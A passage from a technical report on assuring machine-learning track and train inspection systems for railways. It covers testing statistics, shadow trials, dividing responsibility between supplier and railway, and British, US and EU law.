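DIN DKE SPEC 99004 is probably the most immediately useful of these for inspection, because it gives a railway a method for recording the conditions under which its evidence holds. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe weld-inspection software for which experts specified the image brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 mm. ARGO's equivalent might include the distance from the camera to the bogie and the amount of dirt.

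None of the published documents gives a complete method for showing that a learned model is safe enough to replace a railway inspection. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) also finds no standard way to certify deep learning for use on railways.

### Do the existing methods suffice?

Britain's rail industry and regulator are more optimistic than DB's team. GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway, launched an AI action plan on 28 April 2026, according to Rail Engineer's *GBRX launches its rail industry AI plan*. A month later, ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) said GBRX's position was that "wholly new assurance models are not required" to regulate AI effectively, and aligned ORR's own work with that view. Walter and Hegemann had concluded that the current rulebooks did not cover all the AI risks in ARGO's hazard log.

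The two positions are compatible, because GBRX and ORR are talking about the overall framework and DB's team about the technical rules within it. DB stayed within the Common Safety Method by using its provision for cases without a suitable code of practice or reference system. ARGO is therefore some evidence for the British view that the method can accommodate a learned model.

The procedure also leaves a lot of work to the company. DB had a safety department, a group of AI safety experts and a research institute to help it write its own requirements. A small operator would struggle to match that support. Since the full argument trees are unpublished, the next railway will have to repeat much of the work. Without a common standard, two assessment bodies could also disagree about whether the same test results are good enough.

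ORR attributes part of the problem to low awareness of existing standards and guidance. It plans to update its guidance on applying the Common Safety Method to AI by the end of 2026, which should help companies that don't know where to start. But DB's team had searched for relevant standards and guidance and still found gaps. That search is somewhat dated, since the institute's report is from December 2022 and several documents in the table came out later. The newer documents would have made parts of DB's work easier, but they don't specify how many real cracks a test needs or how many misses are acceptable.

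The best evidence for ORR's view would be a published safety argument for replacing a human inspection with a learned model, accepted by an independent assessment body. Neither ORR's plan nor DB's white paper cites one. Until a railway has such an argument, it can follow Adelard's advice to consider the whole system before the AI component. If the evidence can't support replacing the inspectors, the railway can still use the software as an extra check, which requires a much less demanding safety argument.

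## Testing whether the system detects defects well enough

A railway that wants to replace inspectors with software needs to know how many defects the inspectors find, but few railways have measured this. When Walter and Hegemann looked into it for DB's ARGO robot, they found little usable research beyond work such as theoretical error rates for railway staff under different workloads.

### How well people inspect

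The best measurements for track still come from FRA's tests in Virginia and Texas. The inspectors' average miss rate of 57% combined four overlapping groups of problems, many of them minor. The results for safety-critical problems alone show how much individual inspectors differed.

| Site | Safety-critical problems | Share found by each of four inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 40–45 | 20%, 27%, 41%, 58% |
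| Texas | 29–31 | 30%, 45%, 67%, 69% |

Software that found half of these problems would have done better than three of the four inspectors in Virginia and two of the four in Texas. If a railway compares its software with a single inspector, whether the software looks better or worse can depend on which inspector it chooses.

Inspectors usually get out of the vehicle to look at anything suspicious, but in these tests FRA encouraged them to stay inside to save time. Getting out would mostly have removed false alarms, because an inspector who noticed nothing from the vehicle had no reason to stop. The tests also didn't cover inspection on foot, so their figures don't measure a British patroller's recall.

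Inspection results vary between people and, for the same person, from day to day. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. Five inspectors each viewed the same simulated X-ray images of cracked welds twice, about a week apart and in a new order each time. A railway could test its reviewers in the same way.

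The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Inspection Time Study* estimated a theoretical upper limit on how well anyone could inspect track by eye. This limit is useful because training can't help inspectors find defects that nobody could see. The study also used four years of records from FRA's own inspectors to identify defects that the railroads' inspectors tend to overlook. Such records are inexpensive evidence of what human inspectors miss, but they omit defects that both groups missed.

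### Hopetown Junction: was it a miss?

On 31 January 2026 the rails spread under a charter train at Hopetown Junction, near Darlington. Several wheels dropped between the rails and then climbed back onto them, and the train continued to Shildon. Network Rail had inspected the track the day before. RAIB's digest, *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026* (2026), quotes the records of the last five fortnightly inspections, which contain either "no new defects found" or "no actionable defects found".

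Only some of what was wrong was visible on 30 January, so this is not a clear case of a human miss. After the derailment, RAIB found split and rotten sleepers with little solid wood to hold the screws, and wear marks where the chairs, the metal supports that hold the rail, had been moving sideways. The local track engineer had walked the crossover on 15 January to decide whether a passenger train could use it. RAIB found no record of a train crossing between that visit and the derailment, so the track probably looked much the same to the patroller as it had to the engineer.

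| Condition | Visible on 30 January? |
|---|---|
| Rotten and split sleepers | Yes. The engineer had noted poor sleepers 15 days earlier |
| Chairs moving sideways | Probably, from the wear marks, though the charter train may have made some of them |
| Loose screws | Uncertain. The engineer had judged the fastenings tight |
| Rails spreading under load | No. Only a measurement under a train's weight would show it |
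| Broken bolts at a rail joint | No. They almost certainly broke during the derailment |

The records don't show whether the patroller overlooked the rotten sleepers, which would be a miss, or saw them and decided they were neither new nor urgent, which would be a mistake about severity. Software that flagged every rotten sleeper would have scored well here but might not have stopped the train, because the engineer already knew about the sleepers and approved the route anyway. The engineer's team had also measured the gauge through the points by hand and found nothing that required action.

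Anyone using past accidents to compare people with software should list what was visible at the time and score detection separately from the judgement that follows it.

### Labels that people disagree about

Most published results for railway software come from labelled images. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* lists one model that classified track images as defective or sound with 92.5% accuracy, and another that detected fastener faults and foreign objects with 98.14%. These scores measure how often the software agrees with the labels, so they mean little if the labels are wrong.

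For the ARGO robot, DB will use qualified maintenance staff to label the images, because most internet users couldn't judge whether a train part is safe. The staff will follow a written guide with rules, examples and a procedure for updating it. Walter and Hegemann also want to let labellers answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. If many answers are "uncertain", the rules or the training may need improving.

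They suggest checking whether labellers agree by using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two people each mark 20 of 1,000 pictures as cracked, but they have only ten of those pictures in common. They agree on 980 pictures, or 98%. Two people who each marked 2% of the pictures at random would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.1%. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa gives a fairer impression than the 98%, since the two people agree on only a third of the pictures that either of them marked as cracked.

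Kappa also depends on how common defects are. Suppose two labellers, working independently, each recognise 90% of cracks and wrongly mark 1% of sound parts as cracked. Their kappa would be about 0.80 if half the images showed cracks, but 0.57 if one in 50 did. An engineer shouldn't compare kappas from two image collections without checking the share of defects in each.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people who follow the same mistaken guide will agree. This might have happened at Eastleigh if labellers had been told to look for cracked concrete.

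### Repeated places and artificial defects

Data leakage happens when information from the test images gets into training, and it makes software look better than it is. Railways are prone to it because their cameras photograph the same places repeatedly. A train that runs every four weeks takes 13 pictures of each clip in a year. If developers put a random 70% of the pictures into the training set, almost every clip in the test set will also appear in the training set. The software can then score well by memorising a rust stain instead of detecting a missing clip.

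Developers can prevent this by dividing the data by place. Miltiadous (2025) did so in *Leveraging Autonomous Train Operation Cameras for Rail Track Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Miltiadous used 1,610 small rail images from 71 short video sequences and kept all the images from each sequence in the same part of the data. Even so, 1,000 of the images came from only ten sequences, so the data are far less varied than the total would lead a reader to expect.

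Developers can create artificial defects by drawing a crack with a graphics editor, generating one with a neural network or damaging a real part on purpose. Walter and Hegemann require different techniques for the training and test images. Otherwise the software may learn to detect the marks that one technique leaves behind, such as an unnaturally sharp edge, rather than the defects themselves, and then find the same marks in the test.

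They also want qualified staff to check that the artificial images look real, with help from software that measures how similar two images are or tries to detect fakes. The labels need checking too, because a program that draws a crack labels the picture "cracked" automatically, even if the crack is so faint that a person following the labelling guide would call the part sound.

A test report should give separate results for real and artificial defects. Suppose a test contains 480 artificial cracks and 20 real ones, and the software finds all the artificial cracks but only 12 of the real ones. Its overall recall is 98.4%, but its recall on real cracks is 60%.

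### How many defects a test needs

The arithmetic used earlier for false alarms also applies to misses. If software misses a share p of all defects, the chance that it finds every one of n independent test defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect result, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 30 defects therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. The table gives the number of defects needed for stronger claims, and the larger number needed if the software misses one.

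| Claim, with 95% confidence | Defects needed with no misses | Defects needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

How easily a railway can find 299 defects depends on the type. On the stretch of the US Northeast Corridor described earlier, 23 miles would contain about that many defective fasteners. Broken rails are much harder to collect. Britain had 95 in 2016/17, and at that rate it would take the whole network more than three years to produce enough for a test. A camera train would also have to pass each one before anybody repaired it. For a defect this rare, a railway will probably have to accept a weaker claim about how well the system detects it, or keep another inspection that can find it.

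An engineer learns less about detection from inspecting the same flaws repeatedly than from inspecting more flaws. *Methods for Evaluation of Track Inspection Technology Effectiveness* (Bruzek, Maymand and colleagues, 2020) recommends at least 30 samples for each size of flaw, and suggests combining repeated inspections where there are too few. Ten runs over 30 cracks give 300 results, but if dirt hides one crack on every run, those results aren't independent, and the engineer still has evidence about only 30 cracks. Repeated runs are better for testing whether the system gives consistent results.

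They also suggest setting the standard for acceptable performance by testing existing "gold standard" inspections. That standard would be low if the existing inspectors find as few serious problems as some of FRA's did.

### Detection and defect size

A single recall figure hides how detection changes with defect size. If most of the test cracks are long, the software will appear good at finding cracks even if it misses nearly all the short ones. A probability-of-detection curve avoids this by plotting the chance of finding a defect against its size.

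One way to draw the curve is to start with the system's response to defects of known size. Suppose the software gives cracks an average score of 0.1 plus 0.04 per millimetre of length. Individual scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, these invented figures give the following results.

| Crack length | Average score | Chance of detection |
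|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mm | 0.4 | 16% |
| 10 mm | 0.5 | 50% |
| 12.5 mm | 0.6 | 84% |
| 15 mm | 0.7 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would raise the chance of finding a 10 mm crack from 50% to 84%, but it would also cause more false alarms. The engineer can compare the curve with how fast cracks grow. If a crack can grow from 10 mm to a dangerous size between two runs, a 50% chance of finding it at 10 mm isn't enough.

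The curve's reliability depends on the sample used to estimate it. *Application of MAPOD to Handheld Ultrasonic Rail Flaw Inspection* (Bruzek, Einbinder and Tunna, 2026) gives an example based on 30 data points. The estimated chance of finding a flaw covering 25% of the rail head was about 40%, with a 90% confidence interval of about 1% to 96%. US rules require action on some flaws of that size, but such a wide interval gives a railway almost no help in deciding how often to inspect.

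To solve this, they combined a few physical tests with computer simulation. Four months of continuous processing produced 512 simulated responses from an ultrasonic probe. Under their model's assumptions, they were 90% confident that the method would detect a flaw of that size more than 93.5% of the time.

Laboratory tests of the operators were less encouraging. With one small exception, no two operators calibrated the equipment in a statistically similar way, and one operator who calibrated the same equipment six times got inconsistent results. A simulation that assumed perfect calibration would therefore have overestimated how consistent the method is in practice.

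Simulation is also harder for cameras. Bruzek and colleagues compared six kinds of track inspection and judged camera inspection of rail joints less suitable than ultrasonic testing because it would need a new computer model and a dedicated test site. Size hardly matters for missing clips, since a clip is either there or not, but a supplier who claims to detect partly withdrawn clips or visible cracks should say how large the defect must be for the system to detect it.

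### A shadow trial, worked through

In a shadow trial, the railway runs the new system and the existing inspection on the same assets but acts only on the existing inspection's results. Neither team should see the other's results, and both should inspect at nearly the same time. If a maintenance team refits a clip before the camera train arrives, the software will seem to have missed a defect that was no longer there.

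The experiment needs an exception for emergencies. A railway can't leave a broken rail in use for the sake of a test, so someone outside both teams should see the suspected defects that the software ranks as most urgent and be able to stop trains.

Suppose a trial covers track with 200 defects, and a thorough independent check later establishes what both methods found. All the figures are invented.

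| | People found it | People missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 145 | 35 | 180 |
| Software missed it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The software found 180 of the 200 defects, a recall of 90%, and the people found 160, a recall of 80%. Together they found 195, or 97.5%.

An engineer can use McNemar's test, a paired test, to check whether the difference could be luck. The test uses only the 50 defects that one method found and the other missed, leaving out the 150 on which both had the same result. If the methods were equally good, each of those 50 defects would be equally likely to have been found by either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15, in either direction, would then be about 0.7%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

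Finding no significant difference between the software and the inspectors in a small trial doesn't show that the software is as good. If the software found two defects that the inspectors missed, and the inspectors found five that the software missed, the test would show no significant difference, but only because seven disagreements are too few to reveal one.

Without the independent check, the railway would know about only 195 defects. It could estimate the total by capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. The software found 145 of the 160 defects that people found, or 90.6%. If it found the same share of all defects, its 180 finds imply a total of

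180 × 160 ÷ 145 ≈ 199

The estimate is close to the true figure because the two methods' errors in this example are nearly independent. Suppose mud hides another 20 defects from both methods. The true total would be 220, but the estimate would stay at 199 because none of the numbers in the formula would change. The software's real recall would be 82% rather than 90%. Capture-recapture is therefore a poor way to count defects that neither method can detect, which at Audenshaw included most of the broken screws.

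The railway needs to check at least a sample of the track with a third method that can find what the other two can't. That might mean cleaning the clips, taking out screws or measuring the gauge under load. In its tests, FRA sent an independent consultant over the track before anyone else had inspected it, so that other findings couldn't influence the first check. The consultant later returned to examine the places that the inspectors and the geometry system had reported.

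### Whether extra finds can make up for losses

The software in the example finds 35 defects that people miss and misses 15 that people find. If it replaced the inspectors, the railway would find 20 more defects but might still be less safe. Suppose the 35 are single missing clips with intact clips on either side, each with a one in a million chance of causing a derailment before somebody finds it, and the 15 are cracked rails, each with a one in 1,000 chance. On average, finding the missing clips would prevent 0.000035 derailments, and overlooking the cracked rails would cause 0.015, more than 400 times as many.

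Walter and Hegemann write that one could argue that the ARGO robot's misses may be offset by defects that it finds and the worker overlooks, but they leave the question open. One could also argue for allowing such offsets only between functions with the same safety integrity level. That restriction would rule out offsets between functions with very different failure rates, but each level covers a tenfold range, so two functions at the same level can still differ considerably.

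A stricter rule would require the software to do at least as well as people on every type of defect. This rule is easy to understand, but it could block a system that greatly reduces total risk because the system is slightly worse at finding one minor fault. Weighting each type of defect by its risk is better in principle, but the weights for rare, dangerous defects are very uncertain, and an enthusiastic project team could choose weights that favour its system.

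Before weighing the 15 missed defects against the 35 extra finds, the engineer should examine each missed defect. If most are of one type or in one kind of place, the railway can keep human inspection for those cases and still benefit from the extra finds. If they have nothing in common, the railway has no simple way to catch them, and it needs a much stronger case for accepting the misses in exchange for the extra finds. Any cracked rail that an inspector found and the software missed should count against replacing human inspection, whatever the totals are.

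### Speed, light, weather and type of track

A system that performs well in one set of conditions may not perform well in another. In *Autonomous Rail Surface Defect Detection*, Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a drone that photographed rails along one street in Columbia, South Carolina. They flew it at heights of 3, 6, 9 and 12 feet, both directly over the rail and 5 feet to one side.

Their summary reports effective detection from 3 to 9 feet and only partial detection at 12, but their detailed results describe accurate detection from directly above at all four heights. The effect of flying to one side is clearer. The software found no defects from a height of 3 feet and only some from the greater heights. They judged these flights from example videos and gave no detection rate for each position, so readers cannot tell how steeply performance fell.

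The main result, a mean accuracy of 92.6%, should also be read with care. It is an average across types of pixel, and accuracy on defect pixels was 81.7%. Accuracy on the rail surface was 96.4%, so the average works only if it includes a third type, presumably background, at nearly 100%. The researchers also describe making altered copies of their images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same image may be in both.

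Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Three speeds, three kinds of light, three surface conditions and three types of sleeper make 81 combinations. The pairwise method proposed for ARGO can reduce these to nine runs in which every pair of values appears exactly once.

| Run | Speed | Light | Surface | Sleepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mph | Day | Dry | Concrete |
| 2 | 30 mph | Low sun | Wet | Timber |
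| 3 | 30 mph | Night | Muddy | Steel |
| 4 | 75 mph | Day | Wet | Steel |
| 5 | 75 mph | Low sun | Muddy | Concrete |
| 6 | 75 mph | Night | Dry | Timber |
| 7 | 125 mph | Day | Muddy | Timber |
| 8 | 125 mph | Low sun | Dry | Steel |
| 9 | 125 mph | Night | Wet | Concrete |

The plan includes wet concrete at night, but only at 125 mph, and it never includes wet timber at night. For any three of the four conditions, it covers nine of the 27 possible combinations. An engineer who suspects that three particular settings cause a problem together should add a run that combines them. Each run also needs enough defects to reveal a fall in recall, since a run with four missing clips will reveal only a very large one.

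Measuring systems such as a TGMS need a somewhat different test. Bruzek, Maymand and colleagues distinguish repeatability, which is agreement between runs in similar conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement between runs in different ones. They compared a geometry car's readings with a survey of about 500 feet of track and found a correlation of 0.971 at 20 mph. A car whose only error was reading 10 mm too low everywhere would still correlate perfectly with the survey, so an engineer should also check the straight line that best fits the paired readings. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an offset of zero. Their line had a slope of 0.975 and an offset of −0.015 inches (−0.4 mm).

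A strong field test of a camera classifier would cover several lines and seasons in ordinary service, with an independent check of the track. No railway appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026, and the US test programmes covered in a later section mainly concern track geometry. The nearest recent work is Miltiadous's thesis, which used images from cameras on a moving maintenance vehicle in Hamburg. The software scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall for track it hadn't seen in training. The thesis is good evidence that the idea deserves a field trial, although the results varied with how the data were divided, all the images came from daylight hours in one week of September 2021, and experts had yet to verify the labels.

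### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The software is 98% accurate" | Recall and false-alarm rate for each defect type, at the threshold the railway will use and with defects as rare as they are in service |
| "It misses fewer than 1% of missing clips" | At least 299 independent missing clips with no misses, or 473 with one, all from places absent from the training data |
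| "We tested it on 5,000 defects" | The number of separate, real defects, without repeat pictures or artificial images |
| "Experts labelled the data" | Their qualifications, the labelling guide, the kappa, the share of defects in the sample and the number of "uncertain" answers |
| "It finds cracks longer than 10 mm" | A probability-of-detection curve with its confidence limits, based on real cracks near that length |
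| "It is as good as an inspector" | A shadow trial against several inspectors, large enough to reveal a difference that matters, with an independent check and separate results for dangerous defects |
| "It finds more defects, so it is safer" | A list of the defects that only people found, with the risk of each and the inspection that will find them in future |
| "It works in all weathers" | Separate results for each condition and for every pair of conditions, with the number of defects in each |
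| "It will work on your line" | A trial on that line, with its own track types, traffic and dirt |

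## Dividing responsibility between supplier, railway and engineer

A test may show that software misses five cracks in every 100. Somebody has to decide whether the railway can accept that rate, and to explain the decision if a missed crack derails a train. Contracts and job descriptions often describe several people as "responsible" without distinguishing between legal duty, contractual liability, professional responsibility and day-to-day authority to act.

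### Four meanings of "responsible"

At Porthkerry, a rail collapsed after a contractor's analysts had flagged it and Network Rail's testers had rejected the finding. Network Rail had the legal duty to keep the track safe, and no agreement with another company could remove that duty. The contractor was contractually liable to Network Rail for the quality of its analysis. The testers and engineers had a professional responsibility to work within their competence and report their concerns. Network Rail's engineers also had the authority to slow the trains.

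Recognising a defect, having the authority to act on it, controlling the classifier and being liable for an accident often fall to different people or companies. A reviewer may be the first to recognise a dangerous crack but have no authority to stop a train. The supplier controls how the classifier learns, yet its contract may cap what it owes the railway after an accident at one year's fees. This cap binds only the two companies, so it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing either.

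### What British law requires

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) place the main duties on companies that run trains or manage infrastructure. Each main-line company must have a safety management system, the organisation and arrangements that keep its operation safe. It must also assess its risks and put the necessary measures in place. Maintaining or repairing track doesn't by itself make a company an infrastructure manager, so supplying inspection software wouldn't normally do so either.

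ROGS also require the safety management system to describe how the company distributes responsibilities "within the operation". A railway could satisfy that wording with a chart that covers only its own staff and leaves out the supplier that retrains the classifier.

The duty to cooperate has a similar gap. According to ORR's *Duty of cooperation/dispute resolution*, the duty applies to train operators, infrastructure managers and anyone else who must have a safety management system, and ORR intervenes in disputes only as a last resort. RSSB considers the duty effective at well-defined boundaries, such as the one between track and train, but less effective at getting companies to share data. A railway can't judge a classifier without the supplier's data, so it needs a contract that secures access to that data.

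A supplier that also provides the reviewers may have further duties. ORR explains that the ROGS rules on safety-critical work apply to the organisation that controls the workers, whoever employs them. If reviewing images counts as safety-critical work, that organisation must make sure the reviewers are competent, fit and rested. It must also cooperate with railway operators, a duty that a company selling only software may not have.

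The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* reaches suppliers more directly. Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. The supplier must:

- design it to be safe for people at work to use, so far as is reasonably practicable
- carry out the tests needed to achieve that
- tell customers what use it designed or tested the article for, and the conditions for using it safely
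- update that information when a serious risk becomes known

It is uncertain how far section 6 covers a classifier. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that an "article" means machinery, equipment or an appliance, or a component of one. The cameras and computers on a measurement train clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a classifier on the supplier's own servers does. Section 6 also concerns safety while someone at work is using the article, whereas a missed crack may derail a train weeks later. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, adds that the section applies only where more specific product safety law doesn't.

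Section 3 of the Act may be easier to apply. It requires every employer, including the supplier as well as the railway, to protect the public from risks created by its work, so far as is reasonably practicable.

A railway should be careful about what it promises a supplier. Under section 6, a customer's written undertaking to take specified safety steps can relieve the supplier, as far as is reasonable, of the duty of safe design. A supplier might ask the railway to promise that a qualified person will examine every image. If the railway bought the software so that people wouldn't have to do that, it couldn't keep the promise. Even with an undertaking, the supplier would still have a duty to test the product and inform its customers.

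Courts can hold both a railway and its contractor to account for the same accident. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack, later renamed Network Rail, managed the track, and Balfour Beatty maintained it. In 2005 the court fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, which an appeal reduced to £7.5 million. All five managers and engineers who stood trial were acquitted. Individual employees still have a legal duty, under section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, to take reasonable care for the health and safety of anyone their work may affect.

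### ORR's position in 2026

ORR's action plan for AI, published in May 2026, keeps to this framework. ORR says its role is to make sure that companies using AI still meet their existing duties, "not to regulate AI itself". It expects duty holders to include AI risks in their safety management systems and manage them like traditional safety risks. It also wants manufacturers to cooperate more with duty holders.

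The second expectation matters because the railway answers to ORR for a classifier whose training it may never have seen. But the plan doesn't specify what a manufacturer should hand over, or what ORR will do if the manufacturer refuses.

In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised to publish a Digital Safety Strategy with more detail by the end of September. ORR also planned to update its guidance on ROGS and the Common Safety Method between October and December. It doesn't appear to have published either by early December, and its guide to ROGS still didn't mention AI in August.

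ORR's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) is the best public indication of the strategy's contents. It sought a consultant to help draft the strategy in about ten weeks for no more than £25,000. ORR wanted the strategy to set out companies' legal duties, draw on standards such as EN 50716 and call for "robust assurance mechanisms" for AI. It cited a 2017 incident on the Cambrian line in Wales, when four trains ran while temporary speed restrictions weren't showing as active.

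Railways can find out what interests the regulator without waiting for the strategy. ORR already has a specialist digital safety inspector and an inspection tool with 63 questions on subjects including leadership, competence and the supply chain. A railway that doesn't know how its supplier tests new versions of the software will struggle to answer the supply chain questions.

### The track owner and the qualified person in the United States

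Part 213 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the track owner responsible for meeting the federal standards. An owner that knows or has notice of a breach must either repair the track, stop trains or keep operating under the authority of a qualified supervisor, subject to the limits in the rules. The owner can assign responsibility to another company, for example through a lease, but the Federal Railroad Administration may still hold the owner, the other company or both responsible. A contractor that performs a task required by the rules must also follow them.

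The phrase "knows or has notice" is hard to apply to image systems. Suppose a camera photographs a broken joint bar, the software clears it and the picture is stored on the railroad's server. The railroad then has evidence of a breach that nobody has seen. The text of the rule doesn't settle whether an unviewed picture counts as notice. A cautious railroad would assume it might, especially if the software gave the picture a high score.

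The owner must also designate qualified people to supervise track repairs and to inspect for defects. They need at least a year of relevant experience, or a combination of experience and training. They must show the owner that they know the standards, can detect departures from them and can prescribe a remedy. They also need the owner's written authorisation to order that remedy. A qualified supervisor may later review an inspector's order.

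Software can't hold such a designation, so a person must still decide whether a defective rail may stay in use. As with PLPR in Britain, this safeguard doesn't cover cleared items.

### European railway law and the AI Act

The EU's Railway Safety Directive of 2016 makes each train operator and infrastructure manager responsible for its own part of the railway, including the materials and services it buys. The directive is more explicit about suppliers than ROGS is. Manufacturers and service providers must control the risks they create and ensure that their products and services meet the specified requirements and conditions of use. If they learn of a safety risk from faulty equipment, they must correct what they can and warn the others involved. Every vehicle must have an "entity in charge of maintenance", so one organisation is still responsible for the condition of a train's bogies when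 a robot inspects them.

The EU AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Walter and Hegemann reported in 2024 that there was no final agreement on how the Act applied to DB's ARGO robot.

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act is for its use to be listed in Annex III. The annex's infrastructure entry names critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't mention railways. Summaries of the Act often shorten this entry to "critical infrastructure", which can make it seem to include them.

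Another way for an AI system to be high-risk under the EU AI Act is to be a safety component of a product that needs outside approval under certain EU laws. The law on rail interoperability is one of these, but the Act's main requirements don't apply directly to products it covers. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products. Track inspection software also fits this category poorly, because it checks the railway and isn't part of an approved train or length of track.

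Most track inspection software is therefore probably outside the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems, although no court appears to have ruled on the question. A robot such as ARGO may be treated differently because it could count as machinery, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) identifies as a special case under this year's amendment to the Act. A railway could also make another part of its system high-risk without meaning to. Annex III includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a program that graded reviewers might be high-risk even if the crack detector wasn't.

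That amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by the laws to which the Act applies directly.

Even if the Act doesn't bind a railway, its requirements are a useful model for a contract. The company using a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Six months is too short for railway inspection because a missed crack may take longer than that to break a rail.

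### Product liability

An injured passenger may be able to claim directly from the software supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even if it runs on the supplier's servers. The passenger doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was faulty and that the fault caused the injury. (The directive uses the word "defective", but here that describes the software, not the rail.)

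A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was faulty if the supplier doesn't. The supplier is also liable for faults it introduces through an update, and for failing to provide an update needed for safety while the software is under its control. It therefore can't avoid liability for a fault caused by retraining by showing that the original version worked.

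Liability can also move to the railway. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. A railway that retrained a classifier on its own images might meet that description, but one that adjusted the threshold within the supplier's approved range probably wouldn't.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a railway has to rely on its contract to recover the cost of wrecked wagons. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so a supplier that owns the cameras and sells only a list of possible defects might argue that it provides a service. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules, and it is unclear how far these cover software supplied without equipment.

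### A division of the work

None of these laws gives a complete list of who does what. The following division is compatible with them.

| Task | Decides and answers | Contributes | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplier | Duty holder provides local images; qualified staff label them | Independent assessor samples the images and labels |
| Scope | Duty holder | Supplier lists the uses it has tested; responsible engineer describes the track | Independent assessor |
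| Threshold | Responsible engineer | Supplier estimates misses and false alarms at each setting | Independent assessor repeats the estimate on separate data |
| Model update | Responsible engineer accepts or refuses it | Supplier explains the change and repeats the tests | Independent assessor, if the change is significant |
| Review of candidates | Reviewer | Duty holder provides training and enough time | Second reviewer examines a sample |
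| Repair decision | Responsible engineer | Reviewer or inspector reports the defect | Duty holder audits a sample of decisions |
| Incident report | Duty holder | Supplier provides logs; staff give their accounts | Accident investigator or regulator |

A single party makes each decision, but it often depends on another for information. This is clearest for the engineer setting the threshold, who can't estimate how many defects will be missed without test results that usually belong to the supplier. In a national system, the engineer in charge of the track standard also decides on updates, and the local engineer decides on repairs.

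Responsibility for training data is the hardest to assign. The supplier chooses the images and runs the training, so it should answer for the result. But if the railway's own staff labelled broken clips as sound, the supplier could fairly object. The contract can address this by requiring the supplier to check a sample of labels before training and reject any batch that fails.

The assessor should be independent of the project team as well as the supplier. The assessor checks the evidence but doesn't set the threshold, because an assessor who set it would later have to judge their own decision.

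### Contract terms that make it workable

The railway needs access to the test data and logs. The contract should let the engineer and assessor run the software on images that the supplier hasn't seen, and examine the results for each defect type. The logs should record the score, threshold, software version and image for every item, including cleared ones, because a log of candidates alone would not help explain a missed defect. The railway should hold its own copy of the logs and keep it at least until another reliable inspection has covered the same track.

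Notice of changes has to cover retraining, replacement cameras, and changes to image-compression settings and thresholds, as well as new software versions. A contract might require 30 days' notice, new test results and the engineer's written acceptance. The contract also needs a shorter procedure for urgent security fixes and the right to return to the previous version.

Suppliers should also disclose known failures on other railways. If a supplier learns in Norway that frost hides a type of crack, a British customer with the same software needs to know before winter. Section 6 may already require a warning if the risk is serious, but suppliers and customers can disagree about what is serious. A contract can avoid this disagreement by requiring the supplier to report any listed defect the software misses within, say, two working days, without naming the other customer.

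To support investigations, the supplier should keep the exact version of the system that cleared the item and provide staff who can explain it. The supplier should also be able to run the original image through that version again. Confidentiality clauses shouldn't prevent the supplier from giving evidence to the regulator or accident investigators.

These obligations also need to remain in force if the supplier changes owners or becomes insolvent. Omnicom, which built Network Rail's clamp filter, changed owners in 2025. After the Potters Bar derailment of 2002, which killed seven people, ORR prosecuted both Network Rail and its former maintenance contractor, Jarvis. ORR dropped the case against Jarvis because the company had gone into administration, and only Network Rail was fined. The railway therefore has another reason to keep its own copy of the logs, since a right to obtain them is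 little use if the supplier no longer exists.

Suppliers will resist some of this because their models are valuable and an open-ended duty to report every error would be expensive. A railway that can test the software freely can usually do without access to the source code, but it should keep access to the results for cleared items.

### A crack that scored 0.78

In an invented case, a railway runs its software at a threshold of 0.80, where it is expected to miss five in 100 visible rail cracks. On 3 March a train photographs a crack, which the software scores at 0.78 and clears. The next run is due on 31 March. On 24 March the rail breaks and derails a passenger train.

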